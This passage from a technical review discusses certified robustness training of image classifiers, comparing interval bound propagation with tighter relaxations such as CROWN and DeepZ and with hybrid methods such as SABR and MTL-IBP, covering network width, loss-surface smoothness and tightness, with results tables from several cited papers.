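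Widening the network increased certified accuracy in ten of the eleven comparisons that Mao and colleagues report. The exception was IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where certified accuracy fell from 34.17% to 33.98%, although they write that the additional width improved it in all settings. On TinyImageNet, halving the standard width lowered certified accuracy by about 0.7 points with both methods.

Most of these gains are small compared with the variation between training runs. Kaulen and colleagues trained their networks with three random seeds and found standard deviations of up to 0.5 percentage points, so they disregard smaller differences. Only two of the eleven changes in certified accuracy are large enough to count, IBP-R at 2/255 and SABR at 8/255. The fact that nearly all the changes are gains is better evidence that width matters than any single gain. If width had no effect and each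 comparison were a coin flip, ten or more gains out of eleven would occur about 0.6% of the time.

The size of the effect is harder to determine, because the training settings matter just as much. With SABR at 8/255, the wider network reached 51.56% standard and 34.95% certified accuracy. Müller and colleagues had originally reported 52.38% and 35.13% for the standard width, according to figures Kaulen and colleagues collected from the literature. The second-largest gain in the table is therefore slightly smaller than the difference between two sets of results for the same method and architecture. Mao and colleagues argue that the gains match several years of progress in training methods. They may be right, but on these benchmarks that progress is only slightly larger than the effect of tuning.

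Kaulen and colleagues ran a fairer test by searching for good training settings separately for each architecture. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they compared a five-layer network (CNN5), a nine-layer one (CNN9), and CNN7 with the standard number of filters, half as many and twice as many. For each training method, they looked at the Pareto front, the set of networks that no other network beats on both standard and certified accuracy.

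The wide CNN7 did very well over the whole range, which supports the claim about width. With plain IBP, one standard CNN7 was on the front, and the wide version achieved comparable results. With SABR, standard CNN7s made up more than half of the front, particularly where certified accuracy was high. Three standard CNN7s were also on the front for MTL-IBP, which minimizes a weighted sum of the IBP loss and an adversarial loss. The MTL-IBP and CROWN-IBP fronts each also contained a CNN5. Wider networks therefore tend to do better, but their advantage seems to be weaker for methods that rely less on interval bounds over the full region.

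The time limit may have worked against the wide network. Complete verification was limited to 300 seconds per image, and Kaulen and colleagues caution that a short limit can favour smaller models. They also describe the experiment as preliminary. Their results on depth agree with the earlier ones, since they name no CNN9 among the networks on any front. This counts against the idea that deeper networks only need different learning rates or a longer warm-up, because the search could adjust both. But the total number of epochs was fixed, so CNN9 might still have needed longer training.

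Wider networks also need more computing time. The search over training settings with plain IBP took 164 hours for the wide CNN7 and 96 hours for the standard one, and the ratio was similar for SABR.

Outside IBP-based training, width can be a disadvantage. Mao and colleagues cite a 2021 study of adversarial robustness by Wu and colleagues, who found that wider networks had higher standard accuracy but were less stable under perturbations.

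### Widening a layer that is narrower than the input

Mao and colleagues found the largest effect of width in a much smaller experiment, reported at the end of their appendix. They used IBP to train fully connected networks with six hidden layers on MNIST at ε = 0.1.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85.70% | 67.71% | 0.871 |
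| 200 | 88.42% | 73.77% | 0.857 |
| 400 | 90.31% | 79.89% | 0.803 |

Certified accuracy rose by 12 points, far more than in any comparison with CNN7, while tightness fell by only about 8%. The formula for random ReLU networks gives an initial tightness of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ for the narrowest network and about 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the widest, a ratio of 64. Training removed nearly all of this difference, so an architecture's initial tightness is a poor predictor of its tightness after IBP training.

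The bottleneck argument could explain why width matters so much more here. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so all three networks have layers narrower than the input, and widening those layers loosens the bottleneck. Most layers in CNN7 are already much wider than the input. On CIFAR-10, for example, an image has 3,072 values and the first convolutional layer has 65,536 neurons. The only hidden layer narrower than the input is the last one, which is fully connected and has 512 neurons. The wide CNN7 that Kaulen and colleagues describe adds filters to the convolutional layers but keeps this last hidden layer at 512 neurons. Theorem 3.10 therefore gives little reason to expect large gains from widening CNN7, and the gains are small.

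Too little capacity would produce the same pattern. A fully connected network with 100 neurons per layer is small, and its standard accuracy of 85.70% is poor for MNIST, where the IBP-trained CNN7 reached 98.83% at the same radius. More neurons would probably have helped it even if interval bounds had no effect.

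## Why more precise bounding methods train worse networks

IBP training starts from random weights with very loose interval bounds and can end with tight ones. Tight bounds require the paths from each input to each output to agree largely in sign, which restricts the weights. More precise methods such as CROWN need less of this agreement, yet they don't produce better certified networks. Jovanović and colleagues argue that this is because gradient descent is bad at minimising the losses these methods produce.

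### The best weights and the weights training finds

One bounding method is strictly more precise than another if, whatever the weights, it certifies every input that the other one certifies. Suppose r₁ is strictly more precise than r₂, and let CR(θ, ε, r) be the share of inputs that method r certifies on a network with weights θ. Theorem 1 of Jovanović and colleagues is then

$$\max_\theta \mathrm{CR}(\theta, \varepsilon, r_1) \;\ge\; \max_\theta \mathrm{CR}(\theta, \varepsilon, r_2).$$

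With the weights that are best for r₂, the more precise method r₁ certifies at least as many inputs as r₂ does, and it does at least as well with its own best weights. With a perfect optimiser, training with r₁ would therefore never certify fewer inputs than training with r₂.

In practice, hBox does worse than IBP on the MNIST network from the first section (83.7% against 86.8%). Since hBox is strictly more precise, this means that its training missed better weights. Jovanović and colleagues conclude that gradient-based training finds worse weights for more precise relaxations.

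The theorem supports this conclusion only for hBox, because none of the other methods tested is strictly more precise than IBP. On the IBP-trained network, CROWN certified only 46.7% of images and DeepZ only 12.4%. (The table seems to have the CROWN and DeepZ headings swapped, so the figures are assigned here to agree with the main results.) The best weights for CROWN might therefore be worse than the best weights for IBP. Even for hBox, training minimises a loss on the training images, whereas the comparison with IBP uses percentages for test images, so hBox could have fitted the training set better and generalised worse.

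### Continuity and sensitivity

Jovanović and colleagues look for the cause in how the bounds change when the weights change. A bounding method is continuous if a small enough change to the weights never makes its bounds jump. A single ReLU is enough to show that CROWN is not continuous. Let the input x range over [−1, 1] and let the output be

$$y = 1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x + w),$$

where w is the only weight. For w between −1 and 1, the lowest output is exactly 1. IBP gives the ReLU the interval [0, 1 + w], so its lower bound on y is also 1.

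For w ≤ 0, CROWN uses the constant 0 as its lower line for the ReLU, so the bound on y is 1. For w > 0, it switches to the identity, whose smallest value is w − 1, so the bound on y is w. DeepZ uses a line whose slope changes gradually with w.

| w | True minimum | IBP | CROWN | DeepZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 |
| −0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.63 |

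When w passes zero, CROWN's bound falls from 1 to almost 0, although the network hardly changes. Just below zero, the gradient of the bound is 0, so it gives gradient descent no information about the jump. In a large network, every unstable ReLU can cause such a jump.

hBox jumps when a ReLU becomes stable. Take the margin 0.5 + h₁ − h₂ from the first section, now with h₁ = h₂ = ReLU(x + w). While the two units are unstable, hBox gives each its own interval, and the lower bound is −0.5 − w. This approaches −1.5 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 both units become linear, hBox lets them cancel, and the bound jumps to the correct value of 0.5. Gradient ascent on the bound would never get there, because lowering w raises the bound and so the gradient points the other way.

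The IBP and DeepZ bounds are continuous. For an unstable ReLU with input interval [l, u], DeepZ uses the slope u/(u − l). This slope tends to 1 as l rises to zero and to 0 as u falls to zero, so the formula for unstable ReLUs agrees with the formulas for stable ones at those limits. But the slope is a ratio that depends on the weights, so the bound is a curved function of them. In the example, DeepZ's lower bound is (1 + w²)/2, which falls to 0.5 in the middle of a range where the true minimum is constant. Later layers then take ratios of these curved expressions.

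Jovanović and colleagues call this second property sensitivity. They shift the first layer's weights by a distance δ along the gradient and write the output bounds as a ratio of two polynomials in δ. Sensitivity is the highest degree that can occur. For IBP and hBox it is 1, so their bounds are piecewise linear in δ. For CROWN and DeepZ, they derive the upper limit

$$2 \cdot 3^{B} M^{B+1},$$

where M is the number of neurons per layer and B is the number of linear layers minus two. With five linear layers and M = 400, this is about 1.4 trillion. For CROWN-IBP (R), which uses IBP for the inner layers, the limit is about 51 billion. These are worst cases, and a function of enormous degree can still be nearly straight over the distance of a training step. But high degrees allow many local optima in which gradient descent can get stuck.

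Both problems can occur in very small networks. In one network with two hidden layers of ten neurons each, gradient ascent on a CROWN bound crossed a discontinuity in the bound and ended at a lower value than ascent on the IBP bound. In another network of this size, ascent on the DeepZ bound stopped at a poor local maximum, although DeepZ was more precise than IBP along the whole path. Jovanović and colleagues chose these examples from a larger sample as the clearest illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how common such failures are.

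### How well the two properties predict results

Jovanović and colleagues trained networks with each method on several datasets, including FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They certified each network with the method used to train it. The table shows certified accuracy in per cent, at radius 0.3 for MNIST and FashionMNIST, and at 8/255 for the other two datasets.

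| Method | Continuous | Low sensitivity | MNIST, dense | FashionMNIST, dense | FashionMNIST, convolutional | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | yes | yes | 74.0 | 40.4 | 52.0 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| hBox | no | yes | 57.0 | 39.6 | 47.1 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| DeepZ | yes | no | 64.2 | 35.0 | 34.0 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | no | no | 70.5 | 41.1 | 40.0 | 27.5 | 24.3 |
| CROWN | no | no | 57.3 | 30.2 | 31.5 | 23.4 | out of memory |

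IBP is the only method with both favourable properties, and it did best everywhere except on the dense FashionMNIST network. Its lead on the dense MNIST network is not reliable, though. The table shows IBP's best result from ten random seeds, which ranged from 65% to 74% with a mean of 70.7%, and CROWN-IBP (R) reached 70.5% in a single run. On the convolutional MNIST network from the first section, IBP's standard deviation was only 0.56 points, so its leads of 3 to 17 points there are much more convincing.

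The two properties don't predict the order of the remaining methods. CROWN-IBP (R) lacks both, yet it beat the continuous DeepZ on all five networks in the table and on the convolutional MNIST network. Jovanović and colleagues suggest comparing the actual degrees, since DeepZ's limit is 27 times higher on the dense network. This explanation fits the results, but they proposed it after seeing them.

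The paradox also depends on the perturbation radius. Jovanović and colleagues note that it rarely appears at radii as small as 0.1, where DeepZ reached 92.5% and CROWN 91.6% on the dense MNIST network, both ahead of IBP at 89.5%. The number of unstable ReLUs can explain this, because only unstable ReLUs cause jumps and ratios, and a smaller input region makes fewer ReLUs unstable. This also fits the exception in Gowal and colleagues' results, where a linear relaxation beat IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The yes-or-no labels don't account for the effect of radius, since CROWN is discontinuous at any radius.

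Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Jovanović and colleagues deliberately changed the loss surface. They made IBP looser by widening the interval before every ReLU. One version adds a constant ω at both ends, and the other adds an amount that follows a sawtooth between 0 and ω, resetting F times per unit. The sawtooth version is always more precise, and its precision should be about the same for every F. With ω = 1, the constant version reached 80.0% on the convolutional MNIST network. The sawtooth version reached 81.8% with F = 1 but only 57.0% with F = 1,000. So a more precise bound can train a far worse network when its loss surface is rough enough. The jumps at each reset may not be the only cause, because a higher F also makes the bound steeper between them, by a factor of 1 + ωF. With ω = 0.01, the choice of F made no clear difference.

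They also tried to repair the existing relaxations, but fixing one fault usually introduced another. Always using the identity as CROWN's lower line, for example, removes the jump at w = 0 in the example above but adds one at w = −1, where the ReLU becomes inactive. Removing that jump as well makes the relaxation much less precise. None of the modified versions beat IBP.

### Smoothness and the hybrid method CROWN-IBP

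Lee and colleagues independently reached a similar diagnosis. They argue that the tightness of the upper bound determines how well the training problem is posed, while the smoothness of the loss surface determines whether an optimiser can solve it. They measured how much the loss varies along the path that training takes. IBP's loss started higher than that of the more precise methods, varied less along the path, and ended relatively low. They then built a training method with bounds about as precise as those of CROWN-IBP (R) and a loss surface about as favourable as IBP's, which performed best of the four methods they compared.

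Jovanović and colleagues object that the accompanying theory assumes Lipschitz continuity, meaning that the loss changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the weights. The losses for hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP (R) are discontinuous at some points, which violates this assumption. The objection applies only to the theory, because the variation of a discontinuous loss can still be measured.

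Another way to combine precise bounds with an easy loss surface is to use different bounds at different stages of training. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced CROWN-IBP, which does this. CROWN normally substitutes backwards from every layer to find the intervals of its ReLUs, so its computation grows with the square of the depth. CROWN-IBP takes these intervals from IBP and substitutes backwards only once, from the output, so its computation grows linearly with depth. It then mixes the resulting bound with the plain IBP bound, using a weight β on the CROWN part that falls from 1 to 0 while the perturbation radius grows. Training therefore starts with a more precise bound, when random weights make interval bounds almost useless, and ends with IBP alone.

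CROWN-IBP (R) is the same method with β fixed at 1, so comparing the two shows the effect of moving to IBP. Jovanović and colleagues found that lowering β raised certified accuracy on all six networks, for example from 24.3% to 30.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.4% to 86.6% on the convolutional MNIST network. The hybrid also beat plain IBP on four of the six. On the convolutional MNIST network, IBP certified 86.6% of images after hybrid training but none after training with β fixed at 1. Hybrid training therefore produces a network suited to interval bounds, and the CROWN bound mainly helps early in training.

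If so, plain IBP should benefit similarly from a better start. Shi and colleagues added their initialization, batch normalization and warm-up penalties to IBP and reached 34.97% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. This was better than the earlier results they compare with, including those of CROWN-IBP, and reduced the training required by a factor of 20 to 60. Zhang and colleagues report, after asking Gowal and colleagues, that IBP's earlier 31.56% in this setting required an additional adversarial loss, and that IBP certified 26.48% without it.

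### A convergence guarantee for IBP

There is one setting in which IBP training provably succeeds. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, study a network with one hidden layer of m neurons that separates two classes:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\sum_{r=1}^{m} a_r\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_r \cdot x).$$

The output weights aᵣ are randomly 1 or −1 and stay fixed. The hidden weights start as standard normal values, and training changes them by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. There are n training images with d pixels each. The pixel values lie between ε and 1, and no allowed perturbation makes two images parallel, meaning that one is a multiple of the other. For any failure probability δ, IBP training then certifies every training image with probability at least 1 − δ if the network is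 wide enough:

$$m \;\ge\; C\left(\frac{d^{1.5}\,n^4}{\delta^2\lambda_0^2 - C'\,\varepsilon\, d^{2.5}\, n^4}\right)^{2}.$$

C and C′ are constants, and λ₀ is a positive number that shrinks when training on different images moves the weights in similar directions. This form follows from the proof. The published theorem doesn't match the proof, because it has a plus sign in the denominator and some slightly different factors.

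The denominator must be positive, so the perturbation radius ε must be below a limit that extra width cannot raise. (A second limit on ε is less strict for realistic sizes.) For 100 images of 784 pixels, d^2.5 n⁴ is about 1.7 × 10¹⁵, which makes the permitted radius far smaller than any that researchers use. The proof relies on each neuron's weights in a wide network barely moving before the loss becomes small. But when ε > 0, the initial IBP loss also grows with width, because interval bounds are looser on a wider random network, so extra width no longer helps once ε exceeds the limit.

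Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained such networks to tell the MNIST digits 2 and 5 apart. At ε = 0.04, the IBP error stayed far from zero even with 80,000 hidden neurons. At larger radii, training got stuck at random guessing. They kept ε constant, whereas practical IBP training raises it gradually.

The theorem shows that IBP's surface is manageable under extreme conditions, but it doesn't show that CROWN or DeepZ would fail there. In this setting, each neuron's weights move by only a tiny fraction of their length, so the network's tightness must stay close to its initial value, which is almost zero for a wide random network. IBP still certifies every training image because the radius is so small that even very loose bounds fit within the margins.

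### Smoothing the loss surface

If a rough surface is what holds precise relaxations back, smoothing it should let them win. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested this by replacing the loss at the weights θ with its average over random changes to them:

$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta' \sim \mathcal{N}(\theta,\,\sigma^2 I)}\, L(\theta').$$

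They prove that the averaged loss has no jumps and has derivatives of every order, provided L doesn't grow too fast. Averaging also makes local minima shallower. If the standard deviation σ is too small, the poor local minima remain, and if it is too large, averaging flattens the good minima too.

Nobody can compute this average exactly for a real network, so Balauca and colleagues used two approximations. One is PGPE (policy gradients with parameter-based exploration), which evaluates the loss at 128 random pairs of points on opposite sides of the current weights and moves the weights towards points with lower loss, without needing gradients. They use DeepPoly, which gives the same bounds as CROWN. The table gives the certified accuracy, in per cent, of a three-layer convolutional network with 5,000 to 7,000 weights. A complete verifier checked every network, regardless of training method.

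| Dataset and radius | IBP, ordinary gradients | CROWN, ordinary gradients | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23 | 90.04 | 87.02 | 91.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23 | 66.69 | 74.00 | 74.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69 | 36.72 | 34.09 | 38.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72 | 22.97 | 21.75 | 22.19 |

IBP was ahead in all four settings with ordinary gradients. Switching to PGPE put CROWN ahead in all of them, as the optimisation explanation predicts. At the larger radii, however, CROWN led IBP by less than half a point when both were trained with PGPE, and IBP with ordinary gradients was still well ahead of both.

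The comparison between PGPE and ordinary gradients is not quite fair, because every PGPE run started from an adversarially trained network. In a separate MNIST test of the same architecture, the starting network already had a certified accuracy of 94.02%. PGPE on the CROWN loss with 256 samples per step raised this to only 94.19% and took 304 GPU hours. With 1,024 samples per step, it reached 94.50% in 1,192 GPU hours. The comparison between IBP and CROWN under PGPE is fairer, since both started from adversarially trained networks.

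The second approximation, randomized gradient smoothing (RGS), averages the ordinary gradients at two randomly shifted points. It requires only twice the computation of CROWN training. Because it uses the same initialization and schedule as training without smoothing, it isolates the effect of smoothing better than the first approximation does. Balauca and colleagues applied RGS to a five-layer network and compared it with IBP-based methods such as SABR and MTL-IBP, which they tuned for this architecture.

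| Dataset and radius | IBP | CROWN | CROWN with RGS | Best IBP-based method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.82 | 95.95 | 97.15 | 96.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 45.36 | 53.16 | 54.91 | 53.81 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 87.71 | not reported | 87.04 | 88.68 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 29.12 | not reported | 25.25 | 29.62 |

At the small radii, smoothed CROWN training beat every IBP-based method on this network. But on CIFAR-10, CROWN was already almost 8 points ahead of IBP without smoothing, and RGS added less than 2 points. The 2/255 results are therefore good evidence that precise bounds can help training, but weaker evidence that a rough surface had been the main obstacle.

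At the large radii, smoothing was not enough. Balauca and colleagues suspect that certification at these radii requires stronger regularization than CROWN provides, but their figures for 8/255 suggest that training on CROWN bounds produced a less robust network. The network trained with RGS had an accuracy of 25.93% under adversarial attack and a certified accuracy of 25.25%, so almost no images were robust but unprovable. The IBP-trained network had a certified accuracy of 29.12%, which is higher than the RGS network's accuracy under attack.

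RGS may also have smoothed too little. Averaging gradients can reduce the effect of many small bends, but not the effect of a jump, because the gradients on either side don't depend on the jump's height. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS is not guaranteed to follow the true smoothed loss when the original loss is discontinuous.

Computing time is the other obstacle. On CIFAR-10, IBP trained the five-layer network in one hour on a single GPU. CROWN with RGS needed 2.2 GPU hours per epoch, or about 350 for the full 160 epochs. The same computing time gives better results when used to train a larger network. The best smoothed result at 2/255 was 59.34%, on a wider five-layer network. On CNN7, which is too large for CROWN training, plain IBP reached 55.99% and MTL-IBP reached 63.24%.

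### Loss surface and tightness

The optimisation explanation offers a possible reason why training on CROWN or DeepZ bounds goes wrong, namely the discontinuity and sensitivity of those bounds. The tightness explanation of Mao and colleagues uses sign conditions to explain what IBP training does to the weights and why it lowers standard accuracy. Neither explanation predicts the effects that the other addresses. Both can be true, and most of the evidence is compatible with both.

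Two results suggest that more precise bounds cause an optimization problem. In the sawtooth experiment, the more precise bound did worse once its surface became rough, which the restrictions on the weights cannot explain. Training with hBox also did not find the weights that IBP found. But IBP's looser bounds put more pressure on the weights, which might help on unseen images. If hBox also certified fewer training images than IBP, better generalization could not be the explanation for IBP's lead.

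Balauca and colleagues also took IBP-trained five-layer networks and continued training them on the CROWN loss with RGS. Certified accuracy was 29.25% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 25.25% without the IBP stage, and 88.69% on MNIST at 0.3, compared with 87.04%. Good weights for the CROWN loss therefore existed, but training from an ordinary start failed to reach them. This favours the optimisation explanation, but the IBP stage would also have raised the networks' tightness, and the CROWN stage may have depended on that. Measuring tightness before and after the CROWN stage would help to settle this. If tightness fell sharply while certified accuracy held, IBP would have mainly helped training reach good weights, but if tightness stayed high, the restrictions that IBP places on the weights could help make these networks certifiable at large radii.

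## Whether high certified accuracy needs tight bounds

IBP training can make interval bounds almost exact. At large perturbation radii, it raised the tightness τ of a small convolutional network to 0.98. Such tightness comes with restrictions on the weights, but high certified accuracy doesn't always require it. At small radii, networks with very loose interval bounds can have higher certified accuracy than networks with tight ones. Tight bounds also don't guarantee high certified accuracy.

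### Exact bounds on a network that isn't robust

A network with one input and two linear layers that multiply by 2 and then by 3 computes f(x) = 3·(2x), and the sign of the output decides the class. Only one path connects the input to the output, so no terms can cancel and τ is 1. At x = 0.1 with ε = 0.2, the input ranges over [−0.1, 0.3] and the output over [−0.6, 1.8]. IBP returns exactly this output interval. It contains both negative and positive values, so the classifier isn't robust at this input and no verifier can certify it.

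The margin m is 0.6, but a perturbation can change it by up to aε = 1.2, where a is the sum of the absolute values of the margin's coefficients. Tight bounds remove the width that IBP adds to the true output range, but that range may already be too wide for certification.

Rescaling the weights doesn't help, because it leaves τ unchanged and shrinks the margin along with the box. Halving both weights gives the output interval [−0.15, 0.45], which still contains both positive and negative values, so neither a narrow box nor a tight one implies robustness.

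A classifier can also be fully certifiable but useless. If all its weights are zero and its biases favour one class, its output never changes, so IBP certifies every image of that class at any radius. On CIFAR-10, where each class makes up a tenth of the test set, standard and certified accuracy are both 10%. The layer-wise box has zero width, so τ is undefined, but adding a tiny weight along a single path makes τ equal to 1 for the margins that the path reaches.

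High tightness isn't strictly necessary either, even if IBP is the only verifier. The two-unit network from the first section has a τ of 0, yet IBP can certify it if its output weights are small enough. How much tightness an image classifier needs therefore depends on which combinations of margin, sensitivity and tightness training can produce.

### Losses between an attack and an interval bound

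Several training methods push less hard for tight interval bounds than plain IBP does. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) say in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* that better branch-and-bound verifiers motivated these methods. If such a verifier will check the finished network, IBP doesn't have to be able to verify it, so training can trade some tightness for accuracy.

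Adversarial training minimises L(m(x_adv)), where m(x′) is the vector of margins at a point x′, L(m) is the cross-entropy loss at the margins m, and x_adv is the worst point the attack finds. IBP training minimises L(m̲(B_ε(x))), where m̲(B) is the vector of IBP lower bounds on the margins over a box B.

SABR applies IBP to a small box near the adversarial point instead of the whole region. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, choose a subselection ratio λ between 0 and 1 and give the small box the radius λε. They run a PGD attack and then move the point it finds just far enough towards x for the small box to fit inside the full region. If x_λ is the resulting centre, the loss is

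$$L_{\text{SABR}} = L\big(\underline{m}(B_{\lambda\varepsilon}(x_\lambda))\big).$$

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5, ε is 0.1 and λ is 0.2. If the attack raises the pixel to 0.6, SABR centres the small interval at 0.58 and propagates [0.56, 0.60]. At λ = 1 the small box is the whole region and SABR is the same as IBP training, while at λ = 0 the box shrinks to the adversarial point. Kaulen and colleagues also mention multiplying the IBP bounds by a constant below 1 before each activation, which shifts the weight further towards the adversarial loss.

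De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, keep the full region and mix the two kinds of training directly. A coefficient α between 0 and 1 sets the share of IBP. CC-IBP mixes the margins, MTL-IBP mixes the losses, and Exp-IBP mixes the logarithms of the losses:

$$\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{CC}} &= L\big((1-\alpha)\,m(x_{\text{adv}}) + \alpha\,\underline{m}\big),\\
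L_{\text{MTL}} &= (1-\alpha)\,L\big(m(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \alpha\,L(\underline{m}),\\
L_{\text{Exp}} &= L\big(m(x_{\text{adv}})\big)^{1-\alpha}\,L(\underline{m})^{\alpha}.
\end{aligned}$$

Here m̲ is short for m̲(B_ε(x)). De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses expressive if it rises continuously from the adversarial loss at α = 0 to the IBP loss at α = 1. They prove that all three families are expressive, and that SABR is too, with λ in place of α. For the same α, the MTL-IBP loss is at least as large as the other two. This is because cross-entropy is convex in the margins, so a weighted average of the losses is at least as large as the loss at the weighted average of the margins, and because a weighted arithmetic mean is at least as large as the corresponding geometric mean.

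SABR and CC-IBP look quite different, but in a deep linear network they can be the same. Suppose the attack ends at a corner of the region, as it does if every coordinate changes by the full ε. The centre x_λ then lies on the line from x to x_adv, a fraction 1 − λ of the way along, so its margins are λm(x) + (1 − λ)m(x_adv). IBP subtracts a radius that is λ times the radius for the full region. Adding these up gives

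$$(1-\lambda)\,m(x_{\text{adv}}) + \lambda\,\underline{m},$$

which is what CC-IBP puts into the loss when α = λ.

ReLUs break this equality because a ReLU layer's output box doesn't grow in proportion to its input box. A neuron with centre −1 and radius 0.5 is inactive throughout, so its output interval has radius 0. With radius 2, its input reaches 1 and the output interval is [0, 1], which has radius 0.5. Müller and colleagues prove that a ReLU layer's average output radius grows by a larger factor than the input radius whenever negative centres are more common than positive ones of the same size. They observed this imbalance in trained networks, including an IBP-trained one in which only 26.2% of ReLUs were active on unperturbed images. The average ratio of output to input radius is the share of active neurons for a very small box and one half for a very large one. These ratios multiply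 from layer to layer, so reducing λ shrinks the width of the output box by a larger factor than λ itself.

### Methods that split the network or only regularise it

TAPS, which Mao and three co-authors proposed in 2023, splits the network in two. IBP propagates the input region through the early layers to get a box of possible values at a hidden layer. PGD then searches this box for the point that gives the highest loss when passed through the remaining layers, and training uses that loss. The first step can overestimate the worst-case loss because the box may contain hidden values that no input produces, while the second can underestimate it because PGD may miss the worst point in the box. STAPS uses the same method but starts from SABR's small box. The more layers PGD covers, the less training pushes the network toward tight interval bounds.

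IBP-R trains mainly on adversarial examples found in a larger region than the one used for testing. Interval bounds serve only as a weak regulariser. They identify the ReLUs whose inputs may change sign within the region, and training penalises the area of the relaxation that a verifier would later use for these ReLUs. A stable ReLU, whose input cannot change sign, adds nothing to the penalty, however many conflicting paths run through it. IBP-R therefore encourages stable ReLUs more than tight output bounds.

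COLT, by Balunović and Vechev (2020), propagates the input region with the linear relaxation DeepZ instead of interval bounds, and runs attacks inside the relaxed region at hidden layers. As in TAPS, the attack may use hidden values that no input produces, but DeepZ keeps some of the dependencies between neurons that a box discards.

### Why the certificates remain valid

Plain IBP training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but the CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP losses can fall below the worst-case loss. Suppose there are two classes, the attack stops at a point with margin 1, the true minimum margin is −0.2, and the IBP lower bound is −1. The worst-case loss is ln(1 + e^0.2) ≈ 0.80. With α = 0.1, CC-IBP gives 0.37, MTL-IBP 0.41 and Exp-IBP 0.36, all about half the worst-case loss or less. The network misclassifies some inputs in the region, but these losses mostly reflect the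 correctly classified point that the attack found.

SABR has the same weakness. Its loss would be an upper bound if the attack always found the worst point, because the small box would then contain that point. When the attack misses that point, it is almost certainly outside the box. At λ = 0.4, the sides of the small box are 40% as long as those of the full region. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the small box fills 0.4³⁰⁷² of the region's volume, which is less than one part in 10¹²²².

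The final certificates are valid even if the training loss underestimates the worst-case loss, because the verifier doesn't use the training loss. After training, it computes valid bounds over the full perturbation region from the finished weights. Underestimating the worst-case loss during training can still produce a network for which fewer proofs succeed.

Several papers justify their methods on the grounds that training works best when its loss is close to the true worst-case loss. De Palma and colleagues tested this idea on CIFAR-10 for CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR. They trained on 80% of the training images, with five values of the coefficient per radius. The worst-case loss is too hard to compute, so they used an upper bound on it, computed on 100 of the held-out images with 15 seconds of branch and bound per margin. They picked the network with the lowest sum of this bound and the standard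 loss.

The network whose training loss came closest to the branch-and-bound loss was not always the best. At 2/255, the best results came from losses that were higher on average than the branch-and-bound loss. Since the branch-and-bound loss is at least as high as the true worst case, these losses overestimated the worst case on average. At 8/255, the best training losses were lower than the branch-and-bound loss, but they may not have been lower than the true worst case, because 15 seconds of branch-and-bound may have left the bound far too high. The result at 2/255 is enough to refute the general rule that a more accurate loss trains a better network. Some overestimation seems to help, perhaps because it also makes the network easier to verify.

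### Tightness follows the propagated radius

In a linear network, the effect of λ on tightness can be worked out. Let ξ = λε be the radius that SABR passes through IBP. If the attack finds the corner where the margin is smallest, the lower bound that enters the SABR loss is

$$m - a(\varepsilon - \xi) - \frac{a\,\xi}{\tau}.$$

For IBP it is m − aε/τ. If τ is 0.2 and λ is 0.1, IBP training overstates the network's sensitivity by a factor of 5, and SABR overstates it by a factor of 1.4. Raising τ to 0.5 lowers these factors to 2 and 1.1. The same improvement in tightness therefore reduces the IBP loss far more than the SABR loss, and SABR puts less constraint on weights whose paths conflict.

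The radius ε doesn't appear in the term of this formula that contains τ. A larger ε with the same ξ increases the pressure to make the network less sensitive but leaves that term unchanged, so a SABR-trained network's tightness should depend mainly on ξ.

Mao and colleagues found this when they trained three-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with three values of λ and many values of ε. The propagated radius ξ explained most of the variation in tightness, whichever combination of λ and ε produced it. By this relation, SABR at 8/255 with λ = 0.25 should give about the same tightness as IBP at 2/255. The pattern was similar on MNIST, although a smaller ε gave slightly higher tightness for the same ξ, and the relation no longer held for ε above 0.2. High tightness thus mostly indicates that training propagated large boxes, and a network can be trained against large perturbations without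 high tightness.

Mao and colleagues varied λ for CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 to see how lower tightness affects accuracy. As λ fell from 1, tightness (τ) dropped sharply, while standard and certified accuracy both rose until λ reached 0.4, where τ fell below 0.5. The two accuracies did not trade off over this range, and plain IBP training was worse on both. The sweep is better evidence than a comparison of different methods because only λ changed.

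They repeated the sweep with STAPS, varying the number of ReLU layers that the attack covers. Covering more layers again lowered tightness and raised both accuracies. The effect was smaller because STAPS with no attacked layers is equivalent to SABR, which already produces a looser network than IBP does.

Other methods reach higher certified accuracy with far lower tightness, so certification does not require a tightness of 0.5. That value comes from one architecture, radius and training method, with the verifier limited to 200 seconds per image.

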